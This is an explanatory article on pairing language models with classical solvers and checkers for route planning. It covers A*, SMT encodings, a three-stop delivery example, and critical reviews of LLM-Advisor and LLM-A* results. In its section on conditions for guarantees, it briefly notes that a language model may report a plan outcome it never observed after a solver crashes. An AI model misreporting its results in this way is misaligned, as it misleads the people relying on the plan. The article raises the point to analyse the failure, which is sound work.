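# Route planning with a language model and a classical solver: what is guaranteed and where it fails

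## How do a language model and a solver share route planning, and what is guaranteed?

Route planning means choosing a way through a set of places that takes an acceptable amount of time, distance or expense. Examples include a robot's path over rough ground, a drive or train journey across a country, a van's delivery round, and a week's holiday with flights, hotels and museums. Computer scientists have studied such problems since the 1950s and have good algorithms for them, but these algorithms need the problem in an exact form. Some recent planning systems therefore add a large language model, an AI system trained on text and often on images, which can suggest a route from a request in ordinary words or a picture of a map. But nothing in how the model works ensures that the route will meet requirements such as a delivery deadline, so designers use a classical algorithm to check, repair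 or compute the route, hoping to get a guarantee.

The classical part may be a solver or a checker. A solver takes a formal problem, which consists of variables, constraints and an objective, and computes a route from it. A checker has the easier task of testing a finished route against stated constraints and accepting or rejecting it. Anything the language model puts forward is a proposal, whether it is a whole route, a change to one, or a list of waypoints (intermediate points on the route). A route is feasible when it satisfies every constraint, and optimal when no other feasible route of the formal problem has a better objective value.

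### Searching a graph

Most route planning starts from a graph. Its nodes are places, such as road junctions, stations or the cells of a terrain map, and its arcs are the direct connections between them. Each arc has a weight in minutes, metres or money, and the weight of a path is the sum of the weights of its arcs.

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the lowest-cost path by working outward from the start. For every node n it has reached, it records g(n), the cost of the best path to n found so far. It repeatedly takes the unfinished node with the smallest g and updates the g of each neighbour that can be reached at lower cost through that node. A*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, adds an estimate h(n) of the remaining cost and takes the node with the smallest f(n) = g(n) + h(n). The estimate directs the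 search towards the goal. Their example is the airline distance between two cities, which is never longer than the distance by road. An estimate that never exceeds the true remaining cost is called an admissible heuristic. Setting h to zero everywhere is also admissible and turns A* into Dijkstra's algorithm.

The proof that A* finds a minimal-cost path depends on admissibility. Suppose A* were about to stop with a 60-minute path although a 50-minute path exists. Some node on the 50-minute path is then still waiting, with an exact g and an h no larger than the true remaining time, so its f is at most 50. A* would have taken that node first. If the estimate were too high, its f might be 70, and A* would stop at 60 without examining the node. *Correction to "A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths"* (1972), by the three inventors of A*, states that A* with a lower-bound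 heuristic finds a minimal-cost path if any path to a goal exists.

### Many stops and many conditions

In the vehicle routing problem, which Dantzig and Ramser introduced in 1959, a planner assigns a delivery firm's customers to vehicles and orders the visits to minimize total travel cost. In *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models*, Xiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) write the basic version with one yes-or-no variable for each arc, equal to 1 if a vehicle drives it. The objective is to minimize the total cost of the arcs used. A vehicle must enter and leave each customer exactly once. A capacity constraint ensures that if a group of customers wants 25 parcels and a van holds 10, at least three routes leave that group. The same constraint rules out closed loops among customers that never touch the depot, which the other constraints would allow. Time windows, multiple depots and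 charging stops add further constraints.

The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of customers. Exact solvers, such as integer-programming solvers, can prove that a solution is optimal, but their running time can rise steeply with size. Heuristic solvers give up the proof and return good feasible routes within a practical time. (This "heuristic" is a whole method of search, a different thing from the estimate h in A*.)

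An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver often suits trips with many different kinds of conditions better. It takes formulas that combine "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic, and determines whether any assignment of values makes them all true. Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff (2026) use one for factory planning in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*. If such values exist, their solver returns them, and they form a plan. If not, it returns a set of constraints that conflict with each other, called an unsatisfiable core.

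A solver or checker is sound if it never returns or accepts a route that violates the formal problem. A method is complete if it finds a feasible route whenever one exists. Soundness requires an exact definition of a correct plan, which automated planning provides. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as correct if every action is possible in the state where the agent takes it and the last state satisfies the goal. A program can check both conditions mechanically. The language models tested in the paper, working alone, produced valid plans for at most 78% of the solvable tasks.

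The standard test for multi-day trips is *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days and a fixed database of nearly four million records, including flights, restaurants and lodgings. A plan passes only if it meets eight commonsense constraints, such as not repeating a restaurant, and the request's own hard constraints, such as a budget or a room type. Human annotators confirmed that every request has at least one feasible plan.

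### The three-stop example

A very small delivery problem is enough to show most of what can go right and wrong. One van starts at depot D, visits stops A, B and C, and returns to D. The stops themselves take no time, and the drive between two places takes equally long in both directions:

| Minutes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from D | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| from A | – | 10 | 20 |
| from B | 10 | – | 10 |

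The van must reach C by minute 25. The language model proposes D-A-B-C-D, which looks natural, since it begins with the nearest stop and moves on to the next nearest each time. A checker adds up the minutes: A at 10, B at 20, C at 30. That is five minutes late, so it rejects the proposal. With three stops there are only six possible orders, and all of them fit in a table:

| Route | Total minutes | Arrival at C | Feasible? |
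|---|---|---|---|
| D-A-B-C-D | 50 | 30 | no |
| D-A-C-B-D | 55 | 30 | no |
| D-B-A-C-D | 65 | 45 | no |
| D-B-C-A-D | 55 | 25 | yes, just |
| D-C-A-B-D | 65 | 20 | yes |
| D-C-B-A-D | 50 | 20 | yes, and optimal |

The best feasible route visits the stops of the rejected proposal in reverse order. Reversing a round trip changes the arrival times but not the total driving time, so a planner that compares routes only by total driving time cannot distinguish the two.

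An SMT solver takes the same problem as a set of formulas. Let t(A), t(B) and t(C) be the arrival times. The van cannot reach a stop sooner than by driving there directly from the depot, so t(A) ≥ 10, t(B) ≥ 15 and t(C) ≥ 20. One stop in each pair comes first, so either t(B) ≥ t(A) + 10 or t(A) ≥ t(B) + 10, and likewise for the other two pairs. The deadline is t(C) ≤ 25. The constraints t(A) + 10 ≤ T, t(B) + 15 ≤ T and t(C) + 20 ≤ T limit the whole trip to T minutes. With T = 50 the solver returns t(C) = 20, t(B) = 30 and t(A) = 40, which is the route D-C-B-A-D. With T = 49 it reports that no assignment exists, which proves that 50 minutes is the minimum. If the customer at C changed the deadline to minute 19, the unsatisfiable core would contain only t(C) ≥ 20 and t(C) ≤ 19.

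### Five ways of joining the two

Xiu and colleagues sort the vehicle-routing literature by whether the language model writes the formal problem, designs heuristics or routes, or coordinates other tools. For understanding guarantees, it is more useful to sort systems by what the classical component does to the route before it is used. This gives five arrangements, which real systems sometimes combine.

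The check with fallback is the most cautious arrangement. In *LLM-Advisor* (Xiao and Yamasaki, 2025), a robot already has a planner and a baseline route before the language model contributes anything. The language model gets the terrain map with that route drawn on it and may propose another. A checker then tests the new route's endpoints and cost, and whether it stays on the map and avoids obstacles. The new route replaces the baseline only if it is feasible and has a lower cost; otherwise the robot falls back to the baseline. In the three-stop example, suppose the driver's usual round is D-B-C-A-D, which takes 55 minutes. The proposal D-A-B-C-D is faster but reaches C late, so the driver keeps the usual round. D-C-B-A-D would replace it because it is both faster and on time.

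The language model can also influence the search itself. In *LLM-A**, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024) ask it for a few waypoints between start and goal. Their program deletes any waypoint that lies inside an obstacle, then runs A* with an extra term in f, the cost from the node to the current waypoint. This term can push f above the true cost of the best path, so the optimality proof no longer applies. Every step still goes through the ordinary obstacle test, so the path is collision-free but may be somewhat longer than necessary. For the delivery van, this search would plan the route through the streets between A and B, and the language model might suggest a particular bridge. The waypoints in LLM-A* are only hints, but Xiao and Yamasaki describe a version in which A* must connect each waypoint to the next, so a single unreachable waypoint prevents a complete route.

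In the third arrangement, the language model writes a draft and an optimiser repairs it. *Optimizing LLM-based trip planning* (Zhai and Awasthi, 2025) describes how Google's trip planner does this. Gemini, Google's language model, suggests activities, how long each should last and how much each matters to the request. The system looks up opening hours and travel times, fetches some substitute activities, and searches for a feasible itinerary close to the draft. For the van, such an optimiser could start with D-A-B-C-D and try swapping two stops. The only such swap that meets the deadline is A with C, which gives D-C-B-A-D.

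A fourth group of systems uses the language model only to translate and leaves all the planning to the solver. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this for travel requests in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*. The language model first breaks the request into steps ("the first journey happens on day 0") and then turns each step into code that encodes the constraint for an SMT solver. In the three-stop example, the model would write only the formulas above, and a great deal would depend on whether it included t(C) ≤ 25.

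Finally, the language model and the checker can work in a loop. The checker reports that the van reaches C at minute 30, the language model tries another order, and this repeats until a proposal passes or the attempts run out. This loop is the core of the LLM-Modulo framework, described in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024).

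| Arrangement | The language model supplies | The classical part | Guarantee, relative to the formal problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check with fallback (Xiao and Yamasaki) | an alternative route | accepts it if feasible and cheaper, else keeps the baseline route | never costlier than the baseline route; feasible if the baseline route is |
| Waypoints that steer a search (Wang and colleagues) | intermediate points | searches the map with a bias towards them | a collision-free path if one exists and the waypoints are only hints; not always the cheapest |
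| Repair by an optimiser (Zhai and Awasthi) | a draft itinerary | looks for a feasible itinerary close to the draft | fits the opening hours and travel times on record, if the optimiser treats them as hard limits |
| Translation into a formal problem (Hao and colleagues) | the constraints, as code | computes the whole plan | a feasible plan if one exists, or a proof that none does, given enough time |
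| Loop of proposals and criticism (Kambhampati and colleagues) | one candidate after another | rejects each with reasons until one passes | any accepted plan satisfies the hard constraints; perhaps none ever passes |

### From the formal problem to the road

The heading of the last column matters. All five guarantees concern the formal problem, and the person who ordered the delivery cares about the road. Getting from one to the other takes a chain of conditions. The delivered route is certain to be feasible in the world only if

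1. the solver or checker is sound,
2. the formal problem contains every real requirement,
3. the data in it are right, and
4. the route is passed on unchanged.

Let F be the set of routes that satisfy the formal problem and W the set of routes that would work in the world. The first condition ensures that the chosen route is in F. The second and third together make F a subset of W, so the route is also in W. The fourth ensures that the driver gets exactly this route. If any one condition fails, the route may still work, but the argument no longer guarantees it.

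Soundness is the condition engineers can do the most about. The theory behind A* and SMT solvers is well established, and a checker for the three-stop example takes only a few lines of addition and comparison. Using a second language model as the judge would weaken soundness. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues write that such judges "are not verifiers", and one could easily accept D-A-B-C-D simply because it reads like a sensible round.

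The second condition is far harder to secure, especially where the language model writes the formal problem. If the model omits the deadline constraint at C, F contains all six routes. Two of them tie at 50 minutes, and a sound solver may return either. Comparing the answer with a known optimum would not expose the mistake, because the minimum is 50 minutes with or without the deadline. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Objective Equivalence*, describe this problem in vehicle-routing code written by language models, where a missing constraint goes unnoticed whenever it does not affect the optimal value of the test case. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) measures the general problem as the share of formal problems that a solver can solve but that do not match the request.

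People also leave out requirements when they write the checker, sometimes on purpose. Xiao and Yamasaki rely on other parts of the robot's software to handle moving obstacles and to determine whether the robot can physically follow the path. That is reasonable as long as nobody takes "verified" to mean that those requirements were checked too.

Wrong data can make a route fail even when every constraint is in place. In the example, two of the feasible routes reach C at minute 20, five minutes before the deadline, while D-B-C-A-D arrives exactly at minute 25. All three pass a checker, but one slow traffic light is enough to make the last one late. If the drive from D to C takes 26 minutes that morning, the other two also arrive late, including the one that the solver proved optimal. Zhai and Awasthi look up current opening hours because drafts from the language model sometimes include places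 that have recently closed. Benchmarks tend to hide the need for accurate data. In TravelPlanner, the planner and the grading program use the same fixed database, so a price or a timetable cannot be wrong by the benchmark's standard, and even a perfect score would not measure how well a planner copes with stale data.

In the system of Hao and colleagues, the language model rewords the solver's output for the traveller. The solver's proof covers only the values it returned, not the reworded text. If that text lists the stops alphabetically and the van follows that order, it will be late again. A worse failure can occur when the solver crashes and returns no route, because the language model may report an outcome it never observed. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) examines how language models behave after a tool call fails in this way. When other AI agents carry out the plan, they can also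 break it without any visible error. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (2026), Daneshi, Patra and colleagues give a solver's travel plan to booking agents and have to watch for bookings that succeed but contradict the plan or its schedule.

### Why soundness alone promises so little

Even if all four conditions hold, the user is not guaranteed a good route, or any route at all. Soundness only rules out accepting or returning an invalid route, so a checker that rejects everything is sound, and so is a solver that never returns anything.

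A user who needs to be sure of getting some route needs completeness, and the arrangements differ on it. In a loop of proposals, completeness depends on the language model because, as Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge, the system can only accept a candidate that the model eventually generates. If the model keeps proposing routes for the van from the first three rows of the table of routes, the checker will correctly reject them all, while the three feasible orders are never proposed. The check with fallback always returns a route because it has a baseline route from the start, but if that baseline misses the deadline and the proposal is rejected, the driver gets a late route.

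A search that treats its waypoints as hints is complete on its own map, because A* can still reach every place that it could reach without them. Translation is complete for a much wider range of conditions, since the SMT solver will find a plan if the formulas allow one, but this guarantee can fail in two ways. First, the solver may run out of time. Hao and colleagues stop it after 30 minutes per request, and a solver stopped this way has neither found a plan nor shown that none exists. Second, the language model may add a constraint that the user never asked for. Suppose it writes into the formal problem that the van visits A first, perhaps because A is nearest. Both orders that begin with A reach C at minute 30, which is too late. The solver then reports that no route exists, which is true of the formal problem but not of the user's request.

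Soundness does not guarantee a good route. A checker that tests only the deadline will accept both D-C-A-B-D, which takes 65 minutes, and D-C-B-A-D, which takes 50. To guarantee the faster route, someone has to ask for the shortest travel time and use a solver that can prove it has found it, which is often impractical for large delivery problems. Even then, the route is optimal only among those the formal problem can express. For example, Xiao and Yamasaki's robot plans with A* on a coarse grid whose nodes lie 50 map cells apart. Its route is optimal on that grid but may miss better ground between the nodes.

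## What happens when a checker accepts only better routes and otherwise keeps the old one?

In LLM-Advisor, Xiao and Yamasaki use a language model to look for better routes than the coarse grid of the robot's planner allows. This grid, or lattice, has only about a hundred nodes on a map of 500 by 500 cells. A* accounts for the terrain along every permitted connection, but it cannot use a dry track that runs between two rows of nodes.

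### What the language model sees

The language model gets three images: the terrain map with the start and goal marked, the same map with the baseline route drawn in blue, and an example from a different map. The example shows two feasible routes between the same two points, one with a lower cost than the other, to show that a longer route over easy ground can be worth taking. The accompanying text lists the terrain costs, the coordinates of the start and goal, the rough position of the high-cost areas, every fifth point of the baseline route, and that route's total cost, which the model's route has to beat.

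The language model answers "Yes" if the baseline route looks like the best one, or "No" followed by a complete list of waypoints, which may be anywhere on the map. Xiao and Yamasaki instruct it to answer "No" whenever a better corridor is plausible, even if it is unsure. This is reasonable because a bad proposal loses the robot only time, and the design allows for a fair number of rejections.

### The cost, the tests and the proof

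The checker joins consecutive waypoints with straight lines and lists the map cells on each line, using Bresenham's algorithm, a standard way to draw lines on a pixel grid. This turns a route P into a chain of neighbouring cells z(0), z(1), …, z(L). Each cell z has a terrain cost M(z), which on the synthetic maps runs from 1 for the easiest ground to 8 for the worst and is infinite for an obstacle. The cost of the route is

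C(P) = Σ |z(i) − z(i−1)| × M(z(i)), summed from i = 1 to L.

The first factor is the length of a step, which is 1 for a straight step and √2 for a diagonal one. Twenty straight steps over ground of cost 5 have a total cost of 100. A detour of ten diagonal steps away from that line and ten back to it, over ground of cost 1, reaches the same cell at a total cost of 20√2, or about 28.

A proposal Q must begin at the exact start, end at the exact goal, stay on the map and enter no obstacle cell. The checker then accepts it only if C(Q) < C(P) − 0.000001, where P is now the baseline route. The margin prevents rounding errors from counting as improvements. These checks ignore the robot's size, so a route can pass diagonally between two obstacle cells that touch at a corner, because it enters neither. Xiao and Yamasaki leave the robot's size to future work.

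The guarantee follows in three lines. Suppose the baseline route P is feasible, and let R be the route that the robot finally gets.

1. If the checker accepts Q, then R = Q, which is feasible and has C(Q) < C(P).
2. In every other case R = P, which is feasible and has the same cost as before.
3. So R is always feasible, and C(R) ≤ C(P).

The proof doesn't depend on how good the language model is, so a program that proposed random coordinates would have the same guarantee. Xiao and Yamasaki report a "non-degradation rate" of 100% in all their tests of the full system, which shows only that the code works as it should. The language model's contribution has to be measured by how often it finds a better route.

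The proof requires a feasible baseline route and a cost computed the same way for both routes. A sample route description in the first version of the paper, which Xiao and Yamasaki released in March 2025, shows what can go wrong. It lists a cell of the A* route with a cost of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, which is the largest signed 64-bit integer and evidently stands for an obstacle. Adding the other cells' costs makes the sum overflow, so the route's total cost comes out at about minus nine quintillion. A checker that compared proposals with that total would reject every one of them, and the robot would keep a route through an obstacle.

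That first version had no automatic checker. With suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, 432 of 1,000 routes became cheaper, 393 stayed the same and 175 became worse. The acceptance rule would have kept the baseline route in those 175 cases and lost none of the improvements.

The 432 improvements are odd, though, because A* was searching the neighbouring cells of the full map and, with an admissible heuristic, should have left nothing to improve. Either it minimised a different cost from the one used for scoring, or its heuristic overestimated the remaining cost, or some of the "better" routes were not feasible. The 2026 version has a sounder premise, because A* on a coarse lattice can miss lower-cost routes.

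### How often does the language model find a better route?

The 2026 benchmark, MultiTerraPath, has 1,000 Easy synthetic maps and 1,000 Hard ones with more irregular terrain. On the Easy maps, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI language model, made 880 proposals. The checker accepted 520, so the robot got a lower-cost route on 52% of the maps. The other 360 proposals (41% of proposals) were feasible but no better. On the Hard maps, the model made 680 proposals. Of these, 450 were better, which improved the route on 45% of the maps, and 230 (34% of proposals) were feasible but no better. On average, an accepted route reduced the baseline cost by 14% on Easy maps and 16% on Hard ones. Including the maps where the route didn't change, the average reduction is a little over 7% on both.

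None of these 1,560 proposals left the map or hit an obstacle, and all the rejections came from the cost comparison. The obstacle test is still necessary, since a later run on 50 Hard maps produced an infeasible proposal. On this benchmark, though, the checker mostly kept the robot off longer or muddier routes and rarely prevented collisions.

Xiao and Yamasaki also removed parts of the input to see which mattered. The table gives the share of maps with a better final route.

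| Input to GPT-5.5 | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 52% | 45% |
| Without the example from another map | 32% | 20% |
| Without the text description of the baseline route | 40% | 22% |
| Without the description or the drawn baseline route | 42% | 2% |

In the last row, GPT-5.5 had no information about the baseline route, which A* had found on its hundred nodes. It still proposed a route for every Hard map, and 98% of these routes were feasible but had no lower cost than the baseline. When given the baseline route, it could look for one high-cost stretch and bypass it. That is a much smaller task than planning a whole route, and it seems to be the one that the language model can do.

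The baseline route mattered less on Easy maps, and the example from another map apparently mattered more. When the terrain has one obvious detour, the language model may need little more than a reminder that detours can help. *Sentinel* (2026) describes a similar pattern in another system, where a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) redraws routes to avoid hazards called sentinels. The model could often find a way round one sentinel, but when there were several on the route, it sometimes avoided only the first or changed the route without avoiding any. The redrawn routes still improved the system's overall performance.

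### Routes drawn by the language model alone

Without a baseline route or a fallback, the language model does far worse. The first version of the paper already suggested this. GPT-4o alone drew a lower-cost route than A* on 208 of 1,000 synthetic maps and a worse one on the other 792, against the same doubtful baseline as before. The 2026 version includes a large comparison for GPT-5.5 on images from RUGD, a dataset of outdoor scenes in which every pixel has a label such as grass, gravel or tree. Xiao and Yamasaki convert the labels into terrain costs.

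| Scene | Images | Alone: cheaper than baseline | Alone: infeasible | LLM-Advisor: cheaper than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creek | 745 | 3% | 21% | 50% |
| Park | 1,638 | 2% | 12% | 40% |
| Trail | 3,875 | 7% | 3% | 41% |
| Village | 117 | 5% | 9% | 47% |

GPT-5.5 alone beat the baseline route on 332 of 6,375 images (5%), while LLM-Advisor beat it on 2,666 (42%). LLM-A* fell in between, at 19% to 34% depending on the scene. The checker cannot explain this difference. If engineers added a fallback to the routes that GPT-5.5 drew alone, the robot would never take a worse route than the baseline, but it would still get a better one on only 5% of the images. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from the information the language model receives before it answers.

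These images are a strange test of route planning because they show the view ahead, not a map from above. According to Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image datasets, they come from a camera at the front of a small robot, less than 25 centimetres above the ground. A pixel at the bottom of the picture covers a small patch of ground next to the robot, while one near the horizon covers a far larger area. Counting pixels and multiplying by terrain cost therefore measures neither distance nor energy. An earlier version of the paper lists routes "going into the air" among its errors, which can only happen if the routes are drawn across a picture rather than a map.

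There is also less evidence than the number of images implies. The robot filmed most scenes at 15 frames a second while driving at no more than one metre a second, and every fifth frame is labelled, so successive labelled frames are at most about 33 centimetres apart and show nearly the same scene. The 3,875 Trail images come from little more than a dozen videos.

### Were there really 1,000 maps?

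The synthetic results also look odd because every count out of 1,000, including those in the ablations, ends in a zero (for example, 880 proposals and 520 improvements). By chance, only about one in ten would. The RUGD counts, such as 267 and 1,586, look normal.

The paper gives no reason. A likely one is that the authors tested a smaller sample and scaled the counts up to 1,000. Nearly all of the numbers are multiples of 20, which is what a sample of 50 maps would produce. The 450 improvements on Hard maps are an exception, because they would correspond to 22.5 maps out of 50, but they would fit a sample of 100. The first version of the paper also reports results for 1,000 Village images, although the dataset contains only 117. The 2026 version uses the correct number. This does not prove that the synthetic results come from 50 or 100 maps, but until the authors explain the pattern, it is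 safer to read them as if they did.

With 1,000 maps in each group, the seven-point difference between Easy and Hard is about three standard errors and probably real. With 100 maps it is about one standard error, which could easily be chance. In a separate test on 50 maps of each kind, GPT-5.5 improved 21 of each, or 42%. The differences between 40%, 42% and 32% in the Easy column of the ablation table are just as uncertain. The fall from 45% to 2% on Hard maps would be nearly six standard errors even with 50 maps, so it is unlikely to be chance.

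### Would A* on the full map do better?

For comparison, Xiao and Yamasaki run A* on all the cells of each map, with the same costs and obstacles as the checker. They define the gap as the difference in cost between this route and the baseline route, as a percentage of the baseline cost, and calculate how much of it the language model recovers. A rejected proposal recovers nothing. They repeat this for several strides (the distance in cells between neighbouring lattice nodes).

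| Stride | Average gap, Easy | Recovered, Easy | Average gap, Hard | Recovered, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 13% | 2.5% | 13% |
| 20 | 3.4% | 20% | 4.5% | 14% |
| 50 | 8.7% | 35% | 11.4% | 21% |
| 100 | 17.3% | 49% | 20.8% | 30% |

(The averages leave out maps without a gap.)

At stride 50, the setting of the main experiments, the language model closes about a third of the gap on Easy maps and a fifth on Hard ones. A* on the full map closes all of it by definition. No proposal can do better, because the checker turns every proposal into a chain of neighbouring cells, and A* finds the cheapest such chain.

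Engineers could also use a finer lattice instead of a language model. Going from stride 50 to stride 20 cuts the average gap by about 60% on both kinds of map, more than the language model achieves on either.

The checker can reject a bad proposal, but it has nothing to test when the language model wrongly accepts the baseline route and proposes no alternative. In the same analysis, all 1,000 Hard maps had a better route than the baseline at stride 50, but GPT-5.5 answered "Yes" on 320 of them, meaning that the baseline route looked best. If both tables cover the same maps, all 320 answers were wrong.

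The recovery figures are hard to reconcile with the reported savings. Over all Easy maps, the average saving is 0.52 × 14.5%, or 7.5% of the baseline cost. The average gap is 0.88 × 8.7%, or 7.7%, since 88% of the maps had a gap. By these figures, the language model found nearly all of the possible saving, whereas the reported average recovery is only a third. Both can be true if the model almost closed the large gaps and did badly on the tiny ones, because the average recovery gives each map the same weight. It seems more likely that the figures come from different samples or runs. Either way, no route can be better than the one A* finds on the full map.

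A* is also much faster. LLM-Advisor takes a median of 17.5 seconds on Easy maps and 14.7 on Hard ones, nearly all of it spent waiting for GPT-5.5. A robot moving at one metre a second would cover about 15 metres in that time, so Xiao and Yamasaki recommend the method for occasional replanning and keep the baseline route available for immediate use. They did not time a single full-resolution search from start to goal, but they timed LLM-A*, whose A* searches also run on the full map. All of its classical computation, including those searches, takes 0.11 seconds on Easy maps and 0.55 on Hard ones. One long search may take more time than several short ones, but on Hard maps it would have to take more than 25 times as long as all that computation to be as slow as LLM-Advisor.

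### Does it matter that the planner cannot be changed?

Xiao and Yamasaki reply that many robots cannot switch to a full-resolution planner. Engineers have built the rest of the software around the existing planner's route format and running time, and they have validated its behavior. Replacing it could mean redoing much of that work. In the paper's setting, a detailed terrain map becomes available only after the planner is in use, and full-resolution A* serves only as a point of comparison.

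This is a good reason to leave the planner unchanged, but it does not explain why the second route should come from a language model. LLM-Advisor already needs the full terrain map, a program that computes costs on it, and driving software that accepts waypoints off the lattice. Xiao and Yamasaki state that the software in their setting does. An engineer with these can run A* on the full map as a separate program in place of the language model and send its route to the same checker. The deployed planner stays the same, the fallback still works, the three-line proof still applies, and the robot always gets the lowest-cost route on the map.

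A shortage of computing power on the robot would not justify using the language model, since GPT-5.5 runs on a remote server and A* could too. Information about the terrain that the map leaves out would not help either, because the checker compares routes by their cost on the map. For example, if the language model identifies a stretch of low-cost ground as probably flooded and proposes a detour, the checker rejects the detour because its map cost is higher. Under this acceptance rule, the language model can change the route only by proposing one with a lower map cost, and A* already makes full use of the map.

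The language model would have more to offer if there were no cost map yet. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes such a case. For two drives, a generative AI system analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path with waypoints. Engineers then ran the drive commands through a virtual replica of the rover to check that they were compatible with its flight software. Much of the work was interpreting the terrain, whereas LLM-Advisor's benchmark provides terrain that has already been interpreted. A* can find the path on Mars too, once someone has assigned a cost to each kind of ground.

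Accepting only better routes is also more useful when a route is easy to check but hard to optimise. In a large delivery problem, a checker can add up the minutes for a hundred stops almost instantly, but no solver can quickly find the best route. The language model's proposals could therefore still help. To be worth using, though, the model would have to find better routes than a heuristic solver can find in the same 15 seconds.

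## What happens when the language model's waypoints steer the search?

LLM-Advisor tries to improve on the finished route from the robot's planner without changing the planner. LLM-A*, the 2024 system by Meng, Wang and colleagues, instead aims to reduce the computation needed for the search itself. A* with a straight-line distance estimate searches most of a dead end before trying another way, because every cell inside looks close to the goal. A person looking at the map would see the dead end at once, and Meng and colleagues hope a language model can give a similar overview through a few waypoints.

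### How LLM-A* works

The language model receives the map as text that lists the start, the goal and the end points of every wall. One example in the prompt has the start at (5,5), the goal at (20,20), and two walls between them that meet in a corner at (25,10). The sample answer puts one waypoint at (26,9), just outside the corner, and another at (25,23), just past the far end of the vertical wall. A program then processes the model's answer.

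1. It adds the start and the goal to the list if the language model left them out, and deletes every waypoint that lies inside an obstacle.
2. It runs A* with a changed priority, f(n) = g(n) + h(n) + d(n, w), where d(n, w) is the distance from cell n to the current waypoint w.
3. When the search comes to w, the next waypoint on the list takes its place, and the program recalculates f for every cell still waiting.
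4. After the last waypoint, the goal itself becomes w. The search ends when it takes the goal from the queue, and the program traces the path back to the start.

The search has to reach the waypoints, but the final path may miss all of them. In step 4, h and d both measure the distance to the goal. If they use the same formula, f becomes g + 2h. This is weighted A*, an old method that needs no language model and speeds up a search by exaggerating the distance estimate.

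### Why the path may not be the shortest

In the three-stop example, the drive from A to B takes 10 minutes. Suppose this route crosses an old bridge, 3 minutes from A and 7 from B. Another route crosses a new bridge and takes 12 minutes: 4 to a roundabout, 5 more to the bridge and 3 more to B. The language model suggests the new bridge as a waypoint. Let h and d be the exact driving times, which is the best case for the search.

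| Place in the queue | Current waypoint | g | h | d | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bridge | new bridge | 3 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| Roundabout | new bridge | 4 | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| Old bridge | B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| New bridge | B | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| B, over the new bridge | B | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The search expands the roundabout first, then reaches the new bridge and switches its target to B. The new bridge now has a value of 15 and the old bridge 17, so the search expands the new bridge next. It then reaches B with a value of 12 and returns that 12-minute path without looking beyond the old bridge. Plain A* would have compared 10 for the old bridge with 12 for the route over the new one and found the shorter path. The estimate h is admissible, but h + d is not, because at the old bridge it is initially 17, although B is only 7 minutes away.

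The 12-minute path is still a real path. *A Formalism for Optimal Search with Dynamic Heuristics (Extended Version)* (Christen, Pommerening and colleagues, 2025) analyses searches whose estimate changes along the way, as this one's does at every switch. Such a search stays sound and complete under weak conditions, chiefly that the estimate never rules out a place from which the goal is reachable. The distance to a waypoint meets that condition because it is always finite, so it can only delay the search's visit to a place. The paper's proof of optimality requires the estimate to remain admissible throughout, which LLM-A*'s estimate does not.

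Its pseudocode can also produce longer paths because it never reconsiders a cell the search has already processed, even if the search later finds a shorter way there. Christen and colleagues give a six-node graph on which this rule alone leads to a longer path, although the changing estimate is always admissible.

A designer could keep the guarantee by leaving f = g + h unchanged and using the distance to the waypoint only to choose between cells with equal f. Ties are common on a grid, so the waypoints might still save some work.

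### The 2024 results

Meng and colleagues tested LLM-A* on 1,000 start-goal pairs, on maps of 50 by 30 cells, with GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 3. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. All the paths were valid and, on average, about 2.4% longer than the shortest. The search needed 57% of A*'s operations with GPT-3.5's waypoints and 45% with Llama 3's. (The paper at one point calls the second figure a reduction of 45%, but it is the share that remained.) More elaborate prompting didn't help. When GPT-3.5 had to evaluate each point before choosing the next, the share rose to 85%.

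The average excess length of 2.4% is a little misleading. Meng and colleagues estimate that around 90% of the paths were optimal, so the others must have been roughly a quarter longer than necessary on average. For a robot with a limited battery, one such path in ten is a bigger problem than an extra 2.4% on every trip.

The most informative comparison is with a weighted A* whose weight starts at 2 and shrinks during the search. Without a language model, it needed 61% of A*'s operations, and its paths were only 0.24% longer than the shortest. GPT-3.5's waypoints reduced operations by only another four percentage points, and the excess path length was ten times as large. Llama 3's waypoints gave a more meaningful reduction of 16 points.

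The same idea works on networks without coordinates. *LLM-Aided A\* Search in Non-Geometric Network Graphs* (Alabbasi, Ghourab and Alhussein, 2026) adds GPT-4.1's waypoints to a search of road-network graphs in which every connection counts as one step. On graphs with 1,000 nodes, the search expanded an average of 39 nodes, compared with 76 for A\*, and the average path was 0.66 steps longer. The prompt included an estimated distance to the destination for each node, and without those estimates the search expanded 65 nodes. Asking for eight waypoints cut the number of expanded nodes by 52%, but asking for twelve cut it by only 17%.

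### When the route must pass through every waypoint

Xiao and Yamasaki test the stricter variant, also called LLM-A*, in which A* must connect the start, each waypoint and the goal in turn. *A 1000× Faster LLM-enhanced Algorithm For Path Planning in Large-scale Grid Maps* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes LLM-A* this way, but gives the formula with the added term. Anyone comparing results needs to know which variant each experiment used, because a bad waypoint does very different damage in each.

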